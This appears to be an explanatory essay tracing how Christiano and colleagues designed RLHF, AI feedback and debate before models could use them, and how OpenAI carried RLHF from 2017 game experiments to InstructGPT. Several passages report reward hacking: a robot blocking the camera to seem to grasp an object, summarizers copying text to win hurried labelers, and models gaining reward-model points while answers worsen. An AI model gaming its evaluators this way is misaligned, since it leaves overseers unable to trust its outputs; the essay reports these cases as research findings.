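# How much researchers who designed alignment techniques in advance changed their adoption by frontier AI labs

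## The question, the three techniques and a way to measure the difference

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system to produce outputs that people prefer. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have used it to turn programs that continue a text into assistants that answer questions. Paul Christiano began to write about training AI on human evaluations in 2014, before he finished his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. He thought that such training might keep very capable systems under human control. In 2017 he joined OpenAI and, with colleagues, built a version of it. He eventually ran the company's language model alignment team, as Filan said when introducing him on the podcast AXRP. (An AI system is aligned, in Christiano's usage, if it is trying to do what its users want it to do.)

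The small group that proposed RLHF for advanced AI also built it at OpenAI, which makes the group's influence hard to measure. If other engineers at the company had built it from Christiano's essays, their citations would show his influence, and if they had built it in the same year without having heard of him, the essays would clearly have been unnecessary. Because the same group caused both the proposal and the adoption, the order of events doesn't show what OpenAI would have done without that group.

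Two related techniques, AI feedback and debate, have the same tangled history. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 while all three worked at OpenAI. Irving later moved to DeepMind, and Amodei co-founded Anthropic. All three companies are frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A designer here is a researcher who proposed an alignment technique before models could make good use of it. How much earlier did frontier labs adopt the three techniques because designers worked there? Did the labs adopt them in a different form as a result? How much of this adoption would have happened anyway?

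### How the techniques work

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token of a text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and writes by picking one token after another. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that it predicts each next token better. The pretrained model has a lot of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush's name, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further with RLHF and other methods, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

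Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest kind of further training. Developers collect examples of good answers and train the model to reproduce them, token by token. The examples give the model one acceptable answer to each question, but no information about which other answers would have been nearly as good and which would have been terrible.

Reinforcement learning works from scores instead. The system tries something and receives a number, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the system so that highly rewarded behavior becomes more frequent. In a video game the reward can be the points scored, but a tactful email or an accurate summary has no built-in score.

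RLHF uses human preferences to learn how to score a model's answers. Lambert divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already answer users' questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by asking people which of two answers is better, and train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that score higher.

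To get from choices to scores, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two answers A and B it reads

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

where r(A) is the reward model's score for answer A and P(A ≻ B) is the predicted probability that a person prefers A to B. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the choices that people made. The scores remain a stand-in for human judgment, and a language model that trains too hard against them can gain points while its answers get worse, so developers restrain this last step.

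The procedure separates finding out what people want from getting a system to do it. Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, and his colleagues based a research program on that separation in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). Developers now use RLHF alongside other methods. Lambert describes it as one component of post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. Another component is reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer without asking a person.

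In AI feedback, a model judges the outputs instead of a person. The rest of the procedure can stay the same. The model's judgments train a reward model or serve directly as the reward, and the method is called RLAIF when it uses reinforcement learning. AI feedback costs far less than paying people, and it may let developers judge work that is too long or difficult for a person to check unaided.

In debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and reinforcement learning rewards the system that wins. The hope is that a judge who could not have found the right answer alone can recognize it after one debater exposes the flaw in the other's case.

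Amplification, an older proposal by Christiano, underlies both AI feedback and debate. He explained it in 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, a podcast interview from his time at OpenAI. A person begins by training a weak AI. Once the AI is useful, the person uses several copies of it as assistants to make better judgments than before, and those judgments train the next version. This cycle repeats, and by the end the person contributes very little. At every stage, the person and the assistants together should be smarter than the system they are training, even when the person alone is not.

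### What "designed in advance" means

In December 2014 Christiano described an imaginary agent, Arthur, with a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Most writing on AI safety at the time was about how to specify the right goal for a machine to pursue. Christiano thought approval was an easier target, because Hugh would only have to judge the next action, not the entire future of the universe. If Hugh rated carelessly, the likely result was an unhelpful machine, whereas a machine with a slightly wrong goal might work against its owner. The approach limits Arthur's performance, because Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to both of them. To address this, Christiano proposed starting with simple agents and simple overseers and strengthening both in parallel.

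This was a thought experiment in which Christiano set aside what a sophisticated AI would look like and supposed a black box that did the hard work. As an easy case, he imagined a system that could assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language, and asking it how Hugh would rate each action. No such system existed in 2014. A technique was "designed in advance" if its designer had the training scheme, or the outline of one, before there were models that could use it. A technique's readiness date is the date from which models are capable enough for it to be worth using.

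Human evaluation is slow, and much of Christiano's writing over the next two years dealt with that problem. In one scheme, which he called a *human in the counterfactual loop*, the system flips a biased coin whenever it needs human feedback. If the coin lands heads, which is rare, a person gives the feedback. Otherwise the system acts on its prediction of what the person would have said. Because people are seldom asked, they can take as long as they like to answer, and Christiano remarked that a whole democracy could in principle fill the role.

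*Efficient feedback*, an essay by Christiano on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, comes much closer to the later method. Its example is a system that answers questions. Christiano preferred to have people score the system's own answers rather than train it to imitate a database of human ones. Imitation treats every answer unlike the human one as equally bad, and a system trained this way can never do better than the people it copies. The system also learns nothing about the odd turns that a conversation with a machine will take. To save labor, he proposed training an "evaluator", in effect a reward model, to predict the human ratings, and training the question-answering system against it at the same time. He also considered asking people to compare answers instead of giving absolute scores, since comparisons stay meaningful as the system improves, without the constant adjustment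 a fixed scale needs. And he wanted to focus human attention on the cases that would teach the evaluator most.

This looked impractical partly because of how machine learning then used human labor. A set of labeled photographs is expensive to make, but it can train any number of models. Feedback on a system's own answers applies only to that system. A new model gives different answers and needs new ratings, and so does the same model after it has learned a little. Christiano conceded in the essay that the cost might remain an obstacle for a long time. He and his colleagues started from the same difficulty in the 2017 experiment. They called human feedback "prohibitively expensive" as a direct reward for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and wanted to cut the amount of feedback by several orders of magnitude.

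Evaluation takes even longer when the judgments are difficult. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016), a profile for the Future of Life Institute, quotes Christiano as saying that a good evaluation could require several hours of analysis for a decision the machine made in one second. If each evaluation took three hours, a thousand such decisions would take the machine about 17 minutes and a full-time evaluator about a year and a half.

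Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought training on expensive human evaluations was impractical for ordinary reasons like these, and so took little interest in its deeper problems. This is one person's account of his own conversations, and he has an obvious stake in the story, but the cost argument in his own essay makes it believable.

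AI feedback had also been proposed in writing by then. Kumar reports that Christiano proposed having a less capable machine, "System 1", do most of the work of evaluating a more capable "System 2", with people overseeing the process. System 2 would later help to train a third system. Eventually, he told her, "it's effectively just one machine evaluating another machine's behavior." Christiano (2017) summarized the plan in slides from January 2017: an expert trains a weak agent, the expert and agent work together and think longer to find better decisions, and the process repeats.

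By the time he started at OpenAI, Christiano had described in writing a learned evaluator, comparisons in place of scores, a way to choose which cases people should judge, and AI help for the judges. He had not shown that any of it worked on a hard problem. He was also not the first to teach machines from human ratings; the 2017 paper cites a long line of earlier work. Here, "designer" refers to when he argued for these methods and what he wanted them for, which leaves open whether anyone else could have supplied them.

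### Four different claims

"The designers made a difference" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

1. The technique came earlier than it would have otherwise. This needs an estimate of a date in a world without the designers. The gap between that date and the actual one is the lead time.
2. The technique came in a different form. Without the designers, a lab might have built an assistant in the same year from supervised fine-tuning and a list of banned words, with no reward model anywhere in it.
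3. People carried the technique where papers would not have. Publications are available to every lab. If only the labs that hired designers took up a method, that points to something the papers did not transmit, such as practical skill or the standing to argue for the project inside the company.
4. The technique mattered once a lab had adopted it. This is a claim about products and models, and it could be true of a method that any competent team would have found within months.

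Even if safety researchers created RLHF and RLHF led to ChatGPT, it does not follow that there would have been no ChatGPT without safety researchers, because someone else might have created RLHF a little later. The missing factor is replaceability, the degree to which another person would have done the same work if a given person had not. Replaceability is separate from importance, since a technique can be indispensable even when each of its inventors is easy to replace.

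### A simple model of timing

The first claim is the easiest to put into numbers. The following model is an illustration made for this text, and every number in it is invented. Let

$$T = \max(R, I) + L$$

T is the date a frontier lab adopts the technique, R is the readiness date, I is the date a workable design is available, and L is the time that engineering and persuasion take. The lab needs both a capable model and a design before it can begin, so L is counted from the later of R and I.

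Suppose models become capable enough in 2021, the designers have a workable design in 2017, and engineering and persuasion (L) take one year. The lab then adopts the technique in 2022. Without the designers, someone else produces a design in 2020, and L grows to two years because nobody at the lab has experience with the technique or already believes in it. The lab then adopts it in 2023, so the designers' lead time is one year.

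| Case | R | I | L | T | Lead time of the designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the designers | 2021 | 2017 | 1 year | 2022 | – |
| Without them, slower engineering and persuasion | 2021 | 2020 | 2 years | 2023 | 1 year |
| Without them, equally fast engineering and persuasion | 2021 | 2020 | 1 year | 2022 | none |
| Without them, design arrives after readiness | 2021 | 2023 | 2 years | 2025 | 3 years |

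All of that one-year lead comes from L. The designers had their design three years before anyone else, but this added nothing to the lead because both designs existed before the models were ready in 2021. If the lab could have moved equally fast without the designers, the lead would be zero. An early design date affects T only if the rival design would have come after the readiness date. This happens in the last row, where two of the three years come from I and one from L.

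This makes the usual way of giving credit unreliable, because an early I may not have brought adoption forward. Christiano described a learned evaluator years before anyone needed one, but T in the example is the same whether the workable design dates from his essays or from the 2017 experiment. We need to explain L, which depends on whether the lab already had the code, the paid raters and a manager who believed in the project when the models became good enough. Designers who spend the waiting years at a lab can get much of that done early. That seems the most plausible way for them to have brought adoption forward, but such work leaves few traces in publications.

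The model crudely holds R, the readiness date, fixed, although some designers also worked on language models and may have changed that date. It also treats the labs as one actor, though L surely differed between companies.

The model also leaves out differences in the form of the technique. T marks the adoption of "the technique", as if everyone would have adopted the same one. Suppose that in the third row, where the lead time is zero, the lab without designers had settled in 2022 on imitating good answers, while the lab with designers had a reward model it could retrain whenever it wanted different behavior. The two labs would have adopted different techniques in the same year, but the formula would put the designers' effect at zero.

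## How OpenAI took human feedback from proposal to product, 2015 to 2022

In January 2023, two years after leaving OpenAI, Christiano wrote a history of RLHF at the company. He dates his first post on the subject to 2015, although his essay about Arthur and Hugh is from December 2014, and he ends with Jan Leike taking over his team in 2021. He was answering critics in AI safety who thought the work had done harm by making AI more profitable, so he had reason both to play down its effects and to be proud of it. Readers can check his account against the group's papers from 2017 to 2022, whose author lists, footnotes and acknowledgments show who led each project and who had already left.

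### Clips, comparisons and a backflip

When Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered an experiment in which a program that knew the true score of a game would answer the system's questions in place of a human judge. The experiment would show that a practical number of answers was enough. His manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that going straight to human feedback would be more compelling. In the published experiment, Christiano and colleagues hired contractors to judge the system's behavior and, for comparison, also used a "synthetic oracle", a program that always preferred whichever behavior had earned more points.

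The researchers picked simulated robots and video games, where reinforcement learning already worked well. Christiano told TIME that the project came partly from his own thinking about alignment, in which RLHF stood out as "a very early and natural step". He said it also drew on earlier work by others, especially in robotics, on learning what people want in tasks that are hard to specify.

In *Learning through human feedback* (2017), Leike, Martic and Legg report that they worked on the method at DeepMind while Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown worked on it at OpenAI. Both companies therefore had first-hand experience of it by June 2017.

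The system consists of two neural networks. One, called the policy, chooses actions. The other is the reward model, which scores each moment of play. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy plays, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more points from the reward model. The policy never receives the game's own score.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, out of this play and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls them equally good, or declares them impossible to compare, in which case the system throws the pair away.
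3. The system refits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far and hands the new version to the policy.

The reward model scores single moments, but the person judges whole clips. To connect the two, the system adds up the scores over each clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

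This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, applied to clip totals and written as a logistic function of their difference. If the first clip totals 3 and the second 1.5, the formula gives the first clip an 82% chance of being the person's choice. Training fits the model by reducing a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. The penalty is about 0.20 if the person picks the first clip and about 1.70 if they pick the second. In the second case, training shifts the scores so that the same choice would bring a smaller penalty next time. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip.

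Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because a tired contractor can press the wrong button even when one clip is obviously better. This keeps the predicted probability of either choice between 5% and 95%, however far apart the clips' totals are. They also trained several reward models in parallel, usually three, and sent people the pairs on which these models disagreed most. Christiano had wanted to use human attention in roughly this way in *Efficient feedback*. The results were mixed, and on some tasks they were worse than when pairs were chosen at random.

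| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games; better than training on the game's score in Enduro; stuck on the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900, in under an hour | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
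| A two-legged robot moving forward on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Learned |
| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Learned, with lapses when the background changed |

The last three behaviors had no ready-made score. For the backflip, the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the resulting flip as much less elegant than the one trained on human choices. The person making those choices spent less than an hour on them, while the simulated robot went through about 70 hours of experience.

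Human labels usually did as well as the synthetic ones or somewhat worse, with two exceptions. In Enduro, a racing game, a player who acts at random almost never overtakes another car and so learns little from the score. The contractors rewarded any progress toward overtaking, and the system trained on their choices beat a standard one trained on the score. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and their labels worked much better than the synthetic ones. An experiment with only synthetic feedback would have missed both results, so Amodei's advice seems to have been good.

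The experiment also addressed the objection that had kept other researchers away, the cost of human judgment. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. With the two costs so close, there was little to gain from reducing the cost of labeling further. But this answered the objection only for easy judgments, because a contractor needed just three to five seconds for each pair of clips, and Christiano's original worry was about decisions that take hours to evaluate.

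Two failures pointed to that harder problem. When people gave feedback only at the start, a system playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. In another test, a robot meant to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

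### From a failed prototype to GPT-2

Christiano next wanted to apply the method to language. He planned to have a version working in the first half of 2018 and a first prototype of amplification around the end of that year. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, later first author of the papers on the language models GPT-1 and GPT-2, helped him build a trial version. It used an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older kind of neural network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Transformers, the networks used in the GPT models, had not come out yet. The trial version did not look promising enough to scale up.

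That failure is the best dated evidence in this history about when the method was ready. In mid-2017 OpenAI had the design, the designer and a supportive manager, and it had just published a working system for games. It apparently still needed better language models, which would mean the method wasn't ready for language until later. But this was one quick attempt, and Christiano gives no numbers for it.

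Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time. He wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it using debate. Christiano recalls that Irving was more convinced than Christiano himself was that language models were the most important place to work. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language models. The team had to build much of its own infrastructure because others at OpenAI were still developing GPT-2.

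The first results came out in September 2019 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a passage from a book, either cheerfully or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarized Reddit posts or news articles. Workers for the data-labeling company Scale AI saw four outputs at a time and chose the best.

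To keep the model's text natural, the team subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the model's text, r is the reward model's score, and π(y|x) and ρ(y|x) are the probabilities that the model in training and the original model give to that text. β sets how heavily drift from the original model is penalized. For news summaries the team used β = 0.1, so a summary that the model in training is a hundred times more likely to write than the original loses about 0.46 points. Without the penalty, a model rewarded for positive sentiment produced strings such as "easily easily easily!". Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it for music and dialogue.

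The stylistic tasks needed little feedback. After 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the tuned model to the original for 88% of passages on the cheerful task and 86% on the descriptive one. Using four times as many comparisons did not clearly improve the results. The team also trained a model to score well on a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews, but labelers preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time.

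On summarization, the model tuned with 60,000 labels beat a supervised fine-tuned model in 97% of the Reddit comparisons and 80% of the news comparisons. It even beat summaries written by people, 96% and 84% of the time. But it lost to simply copying the first three sentences. The model had mostly learned to copy too, and the researchers called such models "smart copiers". It lifted whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news, although it was good at skipping greetings and other preamble.

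The researchers traced the copying to the labelers. Copied sentences are usually true, and a person in a hurry can check for copying much faster than for quality. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, the copying model had 26 accurate Reddit summaries and 29 accurate news summaries, while the supervised model had 8 and 19. Copying therefore had some merit, but the team had not wanted it. When choosing the best of four summaries, the researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, and with the labelers less than half the time.

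Ziegler and colleagues collected labels continuously while the model trained, because feedback given only at the start had failed in the 2017 experiments. This seemed to help. On Reddit posts, the model beat one trained on labels collected beforehand, by 64% to 36% according to the paper's results table, but by 71% according to its introduction. However, a bug anywhere could stop the whole process, and a careless labeler's judgments could enter the training before anyone noticed. One bug flipped the sign of both the reward and the penalty. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to produce it, in fluent English, while the researchers slept. They decided to collect labels in batches from then on.

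### Summaries good enough to use

Irving left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team, between September 2019 and September 2020 judging by two papers. The September 2019 paper lists Irving as an author with an OpenAI address. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, from September 2020, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues named Christiano as team lead and thanked Irving for his guidance on earlier versions of the project.

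Christiano's group kept the Reddit task but changed how it worked with labelers. It sent them large batches of comparisons, retrained the models between batches, and stayed in close contact through detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. Labelers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Each choice was between two summaries, so guessing would give 50% agreement, compared with 25% in the earlier experiments. In all, the group collected and released 64,832 comparisons.

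They also had better models, built like GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the ones written by Reddit users 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only supervised fine-tuning. Some of the advantage came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model was still preferred about 65% of the time after a correction for length. It also wrote good summaries of news articles without any training on news.

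Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could train a summarization model against a reward model. The summaries improved with light training but got worse with more. Eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preference, so developers using the method have to know when to stop training.

Experience with labelers probably explains a good part of the gain between 2019 and 2020. Ziegler and colleagues had blamed the quality of their data, and the smaller 2020 model was less than twice the size of the 2019 one. But it is hard to isolate the cause, because the group changed the models, the labeling and parts of the algorithm all at once, and pretraining had also improved.

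Gaining that experience took about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning on the larger model (a GPU is the kind of chip that trains neural networks) and thousands of hours of labeling. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality human-written summaries, so they did not test whether supervised fine-tuning would have done as well for the same money. However, they soon made much of what they had learned public by describing their labeling procedure and releasing code and data with the paper.

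Christiano thought the result looked ready for production. Some members of the team began to apply it to OpenAI's products, and Ryan Lowe came to lead that effort. Others worked on tasks where human judges need help from AI systems, the step toward amplification that Christiano had planned for 2018. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) came out of this work. Its acknowledgments thank Irving and Amodei, who had both left OpenAI by then, for their thinking about the research agenda.

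### InstructGPT

Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021. He told TIME that he mainly wanted to return to theoretical research, and that staying had become less attractive because several collaborators had left to found Anthropic. Leike, who had co-authored a 2017 paper with him while at DeepMind, took over the team.

The product that followed was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) names Lowe and Leike as team leads and lists Christiano among the primary authors, noting that he did the work while at OpenAI. This matches Christiano's account, except that he remembers Lowe's effort splitting off into a different team, whereas the paper credits a single Alignment team. OpenAI may have regrouped its staff after he left.

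GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI's customers reached it through an interface for developers. Asked to do something, it often continued the text instead. To change this, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, whom they chose with a screening test, and proceeded in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This set had about 13,000 prompts, some written by contractors and some submitted by customers.
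2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so this was much cheaper than asking about each pair. The researchers trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on the results.
3. Reinforcement learning trained the fine-tuned model against the reward model on about 31,000 customer prompts, again with a penalty for drifting away from the starting point.

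Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. On tasks such as summarizing a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also wrote about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but it did no better on tests of bias and wrote more toxic text when asked for it.

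These comparisons could have been biased toward InstructGPT, because the contractors who supplied the training data also did the main evaluation, and the test prompts came from people using early InstructGPT models. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparisons with new contractors, and separately with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Evaluators still preferred InstructGPT in both cases.

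Reinforcement learning required little additional computing. It took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) for the largest InstructGPT model, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. The method lowered the model's scores on some standard tests of reading and translation, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning. They cared about the loss because a lab may refuse a safety method that makes its models less capable.

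Supervised fine-tuning, the first step in training InstructGPT, is the most useful comparison for judging what would have happened anyway. Labelers preferred the full InstructGPT model to the supervised model about 73% of the time, a clear advantage for RLHF, but the supervised model was already much better than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues collected prompts from customers who tried early InstructGPT models, which, according to a footnote, had learned from demonstrations alone. OpenAI thus offered customers an instruction-following model trained without a reward model before it had finished the one trained with RLHF.

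### What the sequence of people and papers supports

The author lists confirm most of Christiano's account. A dash in the table means that the person is not an author.

| Person | Games and robots, 2017 | GPT-2, 2019 | Summaries, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | First author | Author | Team lead | Author, had left OpenAI |
| Amodei | Author | Author | Author | – |
| Leike | Author, at DeepMind | – (thanked for comments) | – | Team lead |
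| Irving | – | Author, had started the team | – (thanked for guidance) | – |
| Jeffrey Wu | – | Author | Author | Author |
| Lowe | – | – | Author | Team lead |

Christiano is the only person who co-wrote all four papers. Each new team included people from the previous one and kept the same central idea, a reward model trained on human comparisons.

The purpose also stayed the same. The 2017 paper starts from the difficulty of specifying complex goals and argues that communicating them successfully would help with concerns about misaligned AI. Ziegler and colleagues wanted human feedback on language partly because amplification and debate depend on it. Stiennon and colleagues cited longer-term worries about misaligned AI as part of their motivation, and Ouyang and colleagues presented InstructGPT as part of a research program that began with the 2017 paper. The plans came first, which matters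 because such statements are easy to add to a paper afterwards. Christiano had described much of the method before he joined OpenAI, and he and Irving had published their proposals for amplification and debate in 2018, before the first language results.

Designers therefore very likely caused OpenAI's actual adoption of RLHF. They chose the project, led the teams and kept working on it for about three years before anyone began to apply it to OpenAI's products. By 2021 the work could continue without Christiano, Irving or Amodei, but it still had a designer to take over. Leike had helped invent the 2017 system and had published his own research program on reward modeling.

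Christiano's schedule is a reason to be careful about reading foresight into this history. By his own estimate, his target dates for the language version and the amplification prototype were both about 2.5 times too optimistic. The dates of the papers roughly match that estimate. Counting from June 2017, he had allowed up to a year for the language version, which took 27 months, and 18 months for the amplification prototype, which took 51 months if the book-summarizing paper of September 2021 counts as that prototype.

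The team may have delayed because they were waiting for better language models. If so, starting early gained them little during those months, because anyone else could have started when GPT-2 arrived. Or they may have needed the time to build tools and learn how to work with labelers, which would have given them an advantage over a team starting in 2019. Both were happening at once, and Christiano's account doesn't separate their effects. Any advantage from experience may also have been short-lived, since a team starting in late 2020 could read about the batches, the chat room and the copying problem and avoid some of the mistakes.

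OpenAI's history alone cannot show how much later RLHF would have arrived without the researchers who designed it. If Christiano had never joined, Irving might have started the same team in 2018 or gone somewhere else. Without either of them, OpenAI would still have had Radford's language models, customers who wanted their instructions followed, and John Schulman, first author of the paper that introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm used in all three language papers. Ouyang and colleagues remark that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data to suit their own products, so some kind of tuning seems almost certain even without Christiano and Irving.

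It is much less clear whether someone would have added a reward model, and when. Between 2018 and 2021, other people at OpenAI had little reason to start a rival project on human feedback because a team there was already working on it. The lack of a second attempt is therefore poor evidence that nobody else would have made one.

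## Whether language models were scaled up so that human feedback would work

After the 2017 trial with an LSTM failed, Christiano's group needed better language models. Some of the people who wanted to use human feedback then helped build them. Dario Amodei, Christiano's manager, led much of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. If he and his colleagues scaled up the models in order to train them on human feedback, the designers brought forward the readiness date, which is fixed in the simple model of timing.

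The effect could be large. Take the invented dates from before, with models ready in 2021 and adoption in 2022. Suppose that without the designers, someone else would have had a design by 2020, but the models would have been ready only in 2023, and engineering and persuasion would have taken two years after that. Adoption would then have come in 2025, three years later. But two of those three years come from the models being ready later. The labs would have waited only one year longer between having a capable model and training it on human feedback. By making the models ready two years earlier, the designers would have sped up AI in general, which many safety researchers count as a harm.

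### What Amodei and his colleagues said

In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among co-founders that Anthropic published, Amodei called RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up". He explained that earlier models had not been smart enough for it. Chris Olah, a co-founder who studies the inner workings of neural networks, gave another reason, which Amodei confirmed. Olah said that scaling was part of the work of the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI, because the team thought that forecasting AI trends would get other people to take safety seriously.

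Making human feedback work was only part of the reason for scaling up language models. Shortly before, another co-founder had mentioned the fear that a powerful AI might not understand human values. A language model would have to absorb a good deal of people's unspoken knowledge, so language appealed to the group even without training on feedback.

Amodei had given a different account in an interview with Fortune (2023). He said his group at OpenAI believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without end, and that they needed something in addition to scaling. The two accounts are compatible, but in the interview he doesn't tie the belief in scale to human feedback. The interview therefore gives little reason to think that he would have left the models small if nobody had invented RLHF.

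Both statements date from 2023 or later. By then Anthropic was training large models, and some safety researchers blamed its founders for speeding up AI. Saying that they scaled models for safety helps the founders answer that charge, so they may have unintentionally overstated how much safety motivated them. Other former colleagues also dispute the history of this period. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2 in its post about safety.

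A remark Amodei made to the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 is better evidence: "We want a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with." He wanted the model to be strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Hao printed the remark in *Empire of AI*, her history of OpenAI. When Amodei said this, Anthropic did not exist and RLHF had no commercial value, so he had less to gain from the claim. The remark also fits the failed trial of 2017 and the GPT-2 experiments that Ziegler and colleagues published in 2019. Human feedback was very probably one of the reasons OpenAI enlarged GPT-2.

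### GPT-2

The GPT models did not begin as a safety project. Christiano says that Alec Radford introduced generative pretraining at OpenAI with no connection to alignment, and that it was a natural use of transformers, which came out of ordinary language research at Google. He was correcting a reader who had heard that OpenAI built GPT as a safer alternative to reinforcement learning.

According to Hao, GPT-1 attracted almost no attention outside OpenAI, but because of it the company gave Radford more computing power. Amodei was looking for a way to use human feedback on tasks beyond simulated backflips, and GPT-1 was too limited for that. He and Radford began working together. Radford collected a larger and more varied set of texts, while Amodei and other safety researchers trained increasingly large models, the last with 1.5 billion parameters.

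Safety researchers therefore did much of the scaling, at least in part so that human feedback would work. But Radford was going to get a bigger model anyway. Without Amodei's team, he would have had fewer people to train it and perhaps a weaker case for scaling up again.

### GPT-3

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Human feedback did not need a model that large, since it worked well on the group's summarization models, which had fewer than 7 billion.

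The designers also wanted to try more ambitious methods. In the comments on his 2023 history, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano wrote that he had expected debate and related schemes to start working in interesting ways with models the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3. He now thinks that estimate was too low by about two orders of magnitude. Christiano, at least, did not plan on needing the much larger models that these methods turned out to require.

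In Hao's account, Amodei had other reasons to scale up language models by this time. Because of GPT-2, he had come to think that scaling them might be the fastest path to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people. He argued that OpenAI should build the largest model it could as quickly as possible and then hold back its release, so that it would have time to make the model safe before less careful competitors caught up. Christiano recalls another argument that was common at OpenAI, that if AI developed slowly while chips kept improving, a later developer could scale up very suddenly (a "hardware overhang"). Amodei's plan and the overhang argument both concern safety, but neither depends on RLHF.

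Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once to train a single model. Until then, researchers had called a model large-scale if it took a few dozen chips to train. Many colleagues doubted the plan would work, and some preferred to increase the size gradually. According to Hao, OpenAI's leaders had their own reasons for backing Amodei. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and leading researcher, wanted to test his belief that transformers would keep getting better with size. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman wanted to be as ambitious as possible.

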